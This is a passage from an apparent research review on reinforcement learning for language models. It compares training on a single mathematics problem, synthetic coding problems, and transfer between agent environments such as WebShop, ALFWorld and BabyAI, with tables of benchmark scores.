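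The similarity measure is also fairly shallow. A library system and an airline system have different topics, but in both the agent finds a record, checks a rule and makes a change by calling a tool. The least similar half may therefore teach most of the same skills as the most similar half.

### Training on a single problem

The strongest evidence against needing many environments comes from mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained several models on one problem, copied enough times to fill every batch. The table shows average scores over six mathematics benchmarks:

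| Model | Before training | One problem | Two problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

Training the smallest model on one problem worked as well as using 1,209, and two problems worked as well as a different set of 7,500 (a score of 36.7). With one training problem, the model doubled its score on problems it had never seen, whereas an agent trained on a single game level usually fails on other levels. The Llama result is less striking because training on even 1,209 problems barely improved that model.

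Wang and colleagues chose problems on which the model's accuracy had varied most during an earlier training run on all 1,209, but this choice was not critical. When they trained the smallest model on each of 14 problems separately, 12 of the problems raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, by at least 28 points. One of the two exceptions had a wrong answer in the dataset, and the other was too hard for the model to solve. The scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the point in training where each model did best on the test, but the researchers chose the scores for the larger training sets the same way.

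The model learned to solve its single training problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. One run gained another 9.9 points on average between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's written reasoning on the training problem became an unreadable mix of languages that still contained the correct steps, while its answers to new problems remained readable and accurate. Unlike the game agents, it overfitted to its training problem without losing its gains on other problems.

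### What the single problem brings out

Wang and colleagues think their result supports the view that the base models could already reason well, and that reinforcement learning mainly brings this ability out. In one of their best training problems, the model has to find the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. The pressure is P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area and V is the wind speed. The model has to find k = 1/256 from one case and then calculate V as the cube root of 2,048.

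Before any training, the model usually got every step of the problem right except the last, and 58% of its final answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The dataset gives the answer as 12.8, so training rewarded the model for a slightly wrong answer. Training on this problem alone still improved the model as much as training on any other single problem.

The researchers then changed the reward for this problem and measured the effect on MATH500:

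| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| No reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4 |
| Reward for an absurd answer (929725) | 64.4 |
| Reward for a wrong answer the model sometimes gives (4) | 57.0 |
| Reward for the correct answer (12.7) | 73.4 |
| Reward for the dataset's answer (12.8) | 74.8 |

About 70% of the improvement appears when the model gets a bonus for varied output but no reward for correctness. Such a bonus can't teach the model new mathematics, so most of this gain must come from better use of abilities it already had. Part of the gain comes from correcting the format of answers. On one test problem, for example, the untrained model kept repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues found that fixing such faults explains a large part of the gain from both single problems and the full set, although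 the sail problem also produced some improvement beyond that.

Training on one problem can therefore match training on 1,209 partly because both correct the same faults, which takes very little data. The number of problems should matter more for a model with fewer of these faults. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long worked solutions, fits this prediction. Its average score rose from 37.4 to 44.3 with one problem, 46.8 with four, 47.9 with 16, and higher still with all 1,209.

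RLVE's results fit the same explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was one of the four models that improved as the number of environments grew. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had been through so much reinforcement learning that it can't have had many simple faults left to correct, yet it also did better with more environments. Neither RLVE nor the one-problem study used RLVE's held-out environments to test a model trained on a single mathematics problem. Those environments require procedures such as working through an algorithm by hand, which a problem about a sail may not bring out.

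The two experiments also measure different things. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of problems within one subject, training on mathematics and testing mostly on mathematics. They found some transfer to general science questions. On the easier part of the ARC test, the smallest model's score rose from 48.0% to 55.8% after training on one geometry problem, but fell to 42.2% after training on all 1,209 problems. Training on more problems of one kind can therefore make a model worse at other things.

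### More problems or more varied ones

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit from adding more coding problems of the same kind. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, they trained Qwen3-8B Base on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems, with three runs on each set. Progress levelled off early in both cases.

They then added 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones without increasing the total amount of training, so the model saw each problem fewer times. Training on this mixture gave better results on most of the coding measures than training on the 81,000 real problems. A large model wrote the synthetic problems, using pieces of existing code as inspiration. It checked how often a weaker version of itself could solve each problem and produced easier or harder variants over six rounds. The improvement could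 therefore come from the graded difficulty as well as from variety.

Another comparison tests the effect of variety more directly. One set of new problems was inspired by solutions to the real problems, so it consisted of variations on material the model already had. The other set was inspired by random pieces of open-source code. When the two sets were matched for difficulty, the one based on random code led to better coding scores. This supports the idea that what the problems cover matters more than how many there are, although all of them are the same kind of task and would count as one environment in RLVE.

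### Moving to an environment with different rules

In the tests of tool use, the agent mostly does familiar things in a new setting. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied a harder change, in which the observations and available actions also differ. They used five environments: WebShop, where the agent buys products from a simulated shop; SearchQA, where it answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes Minecraft items from a list of recipes; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text; and BabyAI, a small grid world.

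They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment and tested it in all five. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over eight attempts per task:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
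| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised an agent's score by an average of 41 points in its own environment, but by only 3.4 points in the other four. Most of that 3.4-point gain comes from BabyAI, where every agent trained elsewhere improved. Without the BabyAI tests, the average gain in unfamiliar environments is 1.7 points. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with an average gain of 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments.

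The agents handled new tasks in a familiar environment far better than they handled new environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. An agent can therefore generalise very well across the tasks of one environment but hardly at all to another environment, so the number of training tasks cannot stand in for the number of environments.

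Transfer was best between environments that call for the same skill. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. The worst case was training on BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step. Agents came to rely on the list, and their WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 because WebShop doesn't provide one. The list resembles the false cues in the game studies, since it was always present in training but missing in the test.

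A difference in interface probably explains the contrast with EnvScaler's dissimilar environments. EnvScaler's training and test environments differ in topic, but in all of them the agent calls named tools and reads their output. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent that starts with the wrong habits gets no information about how to correct them.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment and then a second, and tested them in the remaining three. Training in WebShop alone raised the TextCraft score by 7 points, while training in WebShop and then another environment raised it by 10 to 16. A second environment also means more training, so the extra gain may not come only from variety. All three agents that trained in TextCraft and then another environment got worse at ALFWorld, so adding a second environment didn't always help.

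The order of training could matter as much as adding an environment. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than agents that trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first step towards the stricter SearchQA. Training in BabyAI second could undo earlier gains. Agents trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but after further training in BabyAI they scored 23.0, below the untrained model's score.
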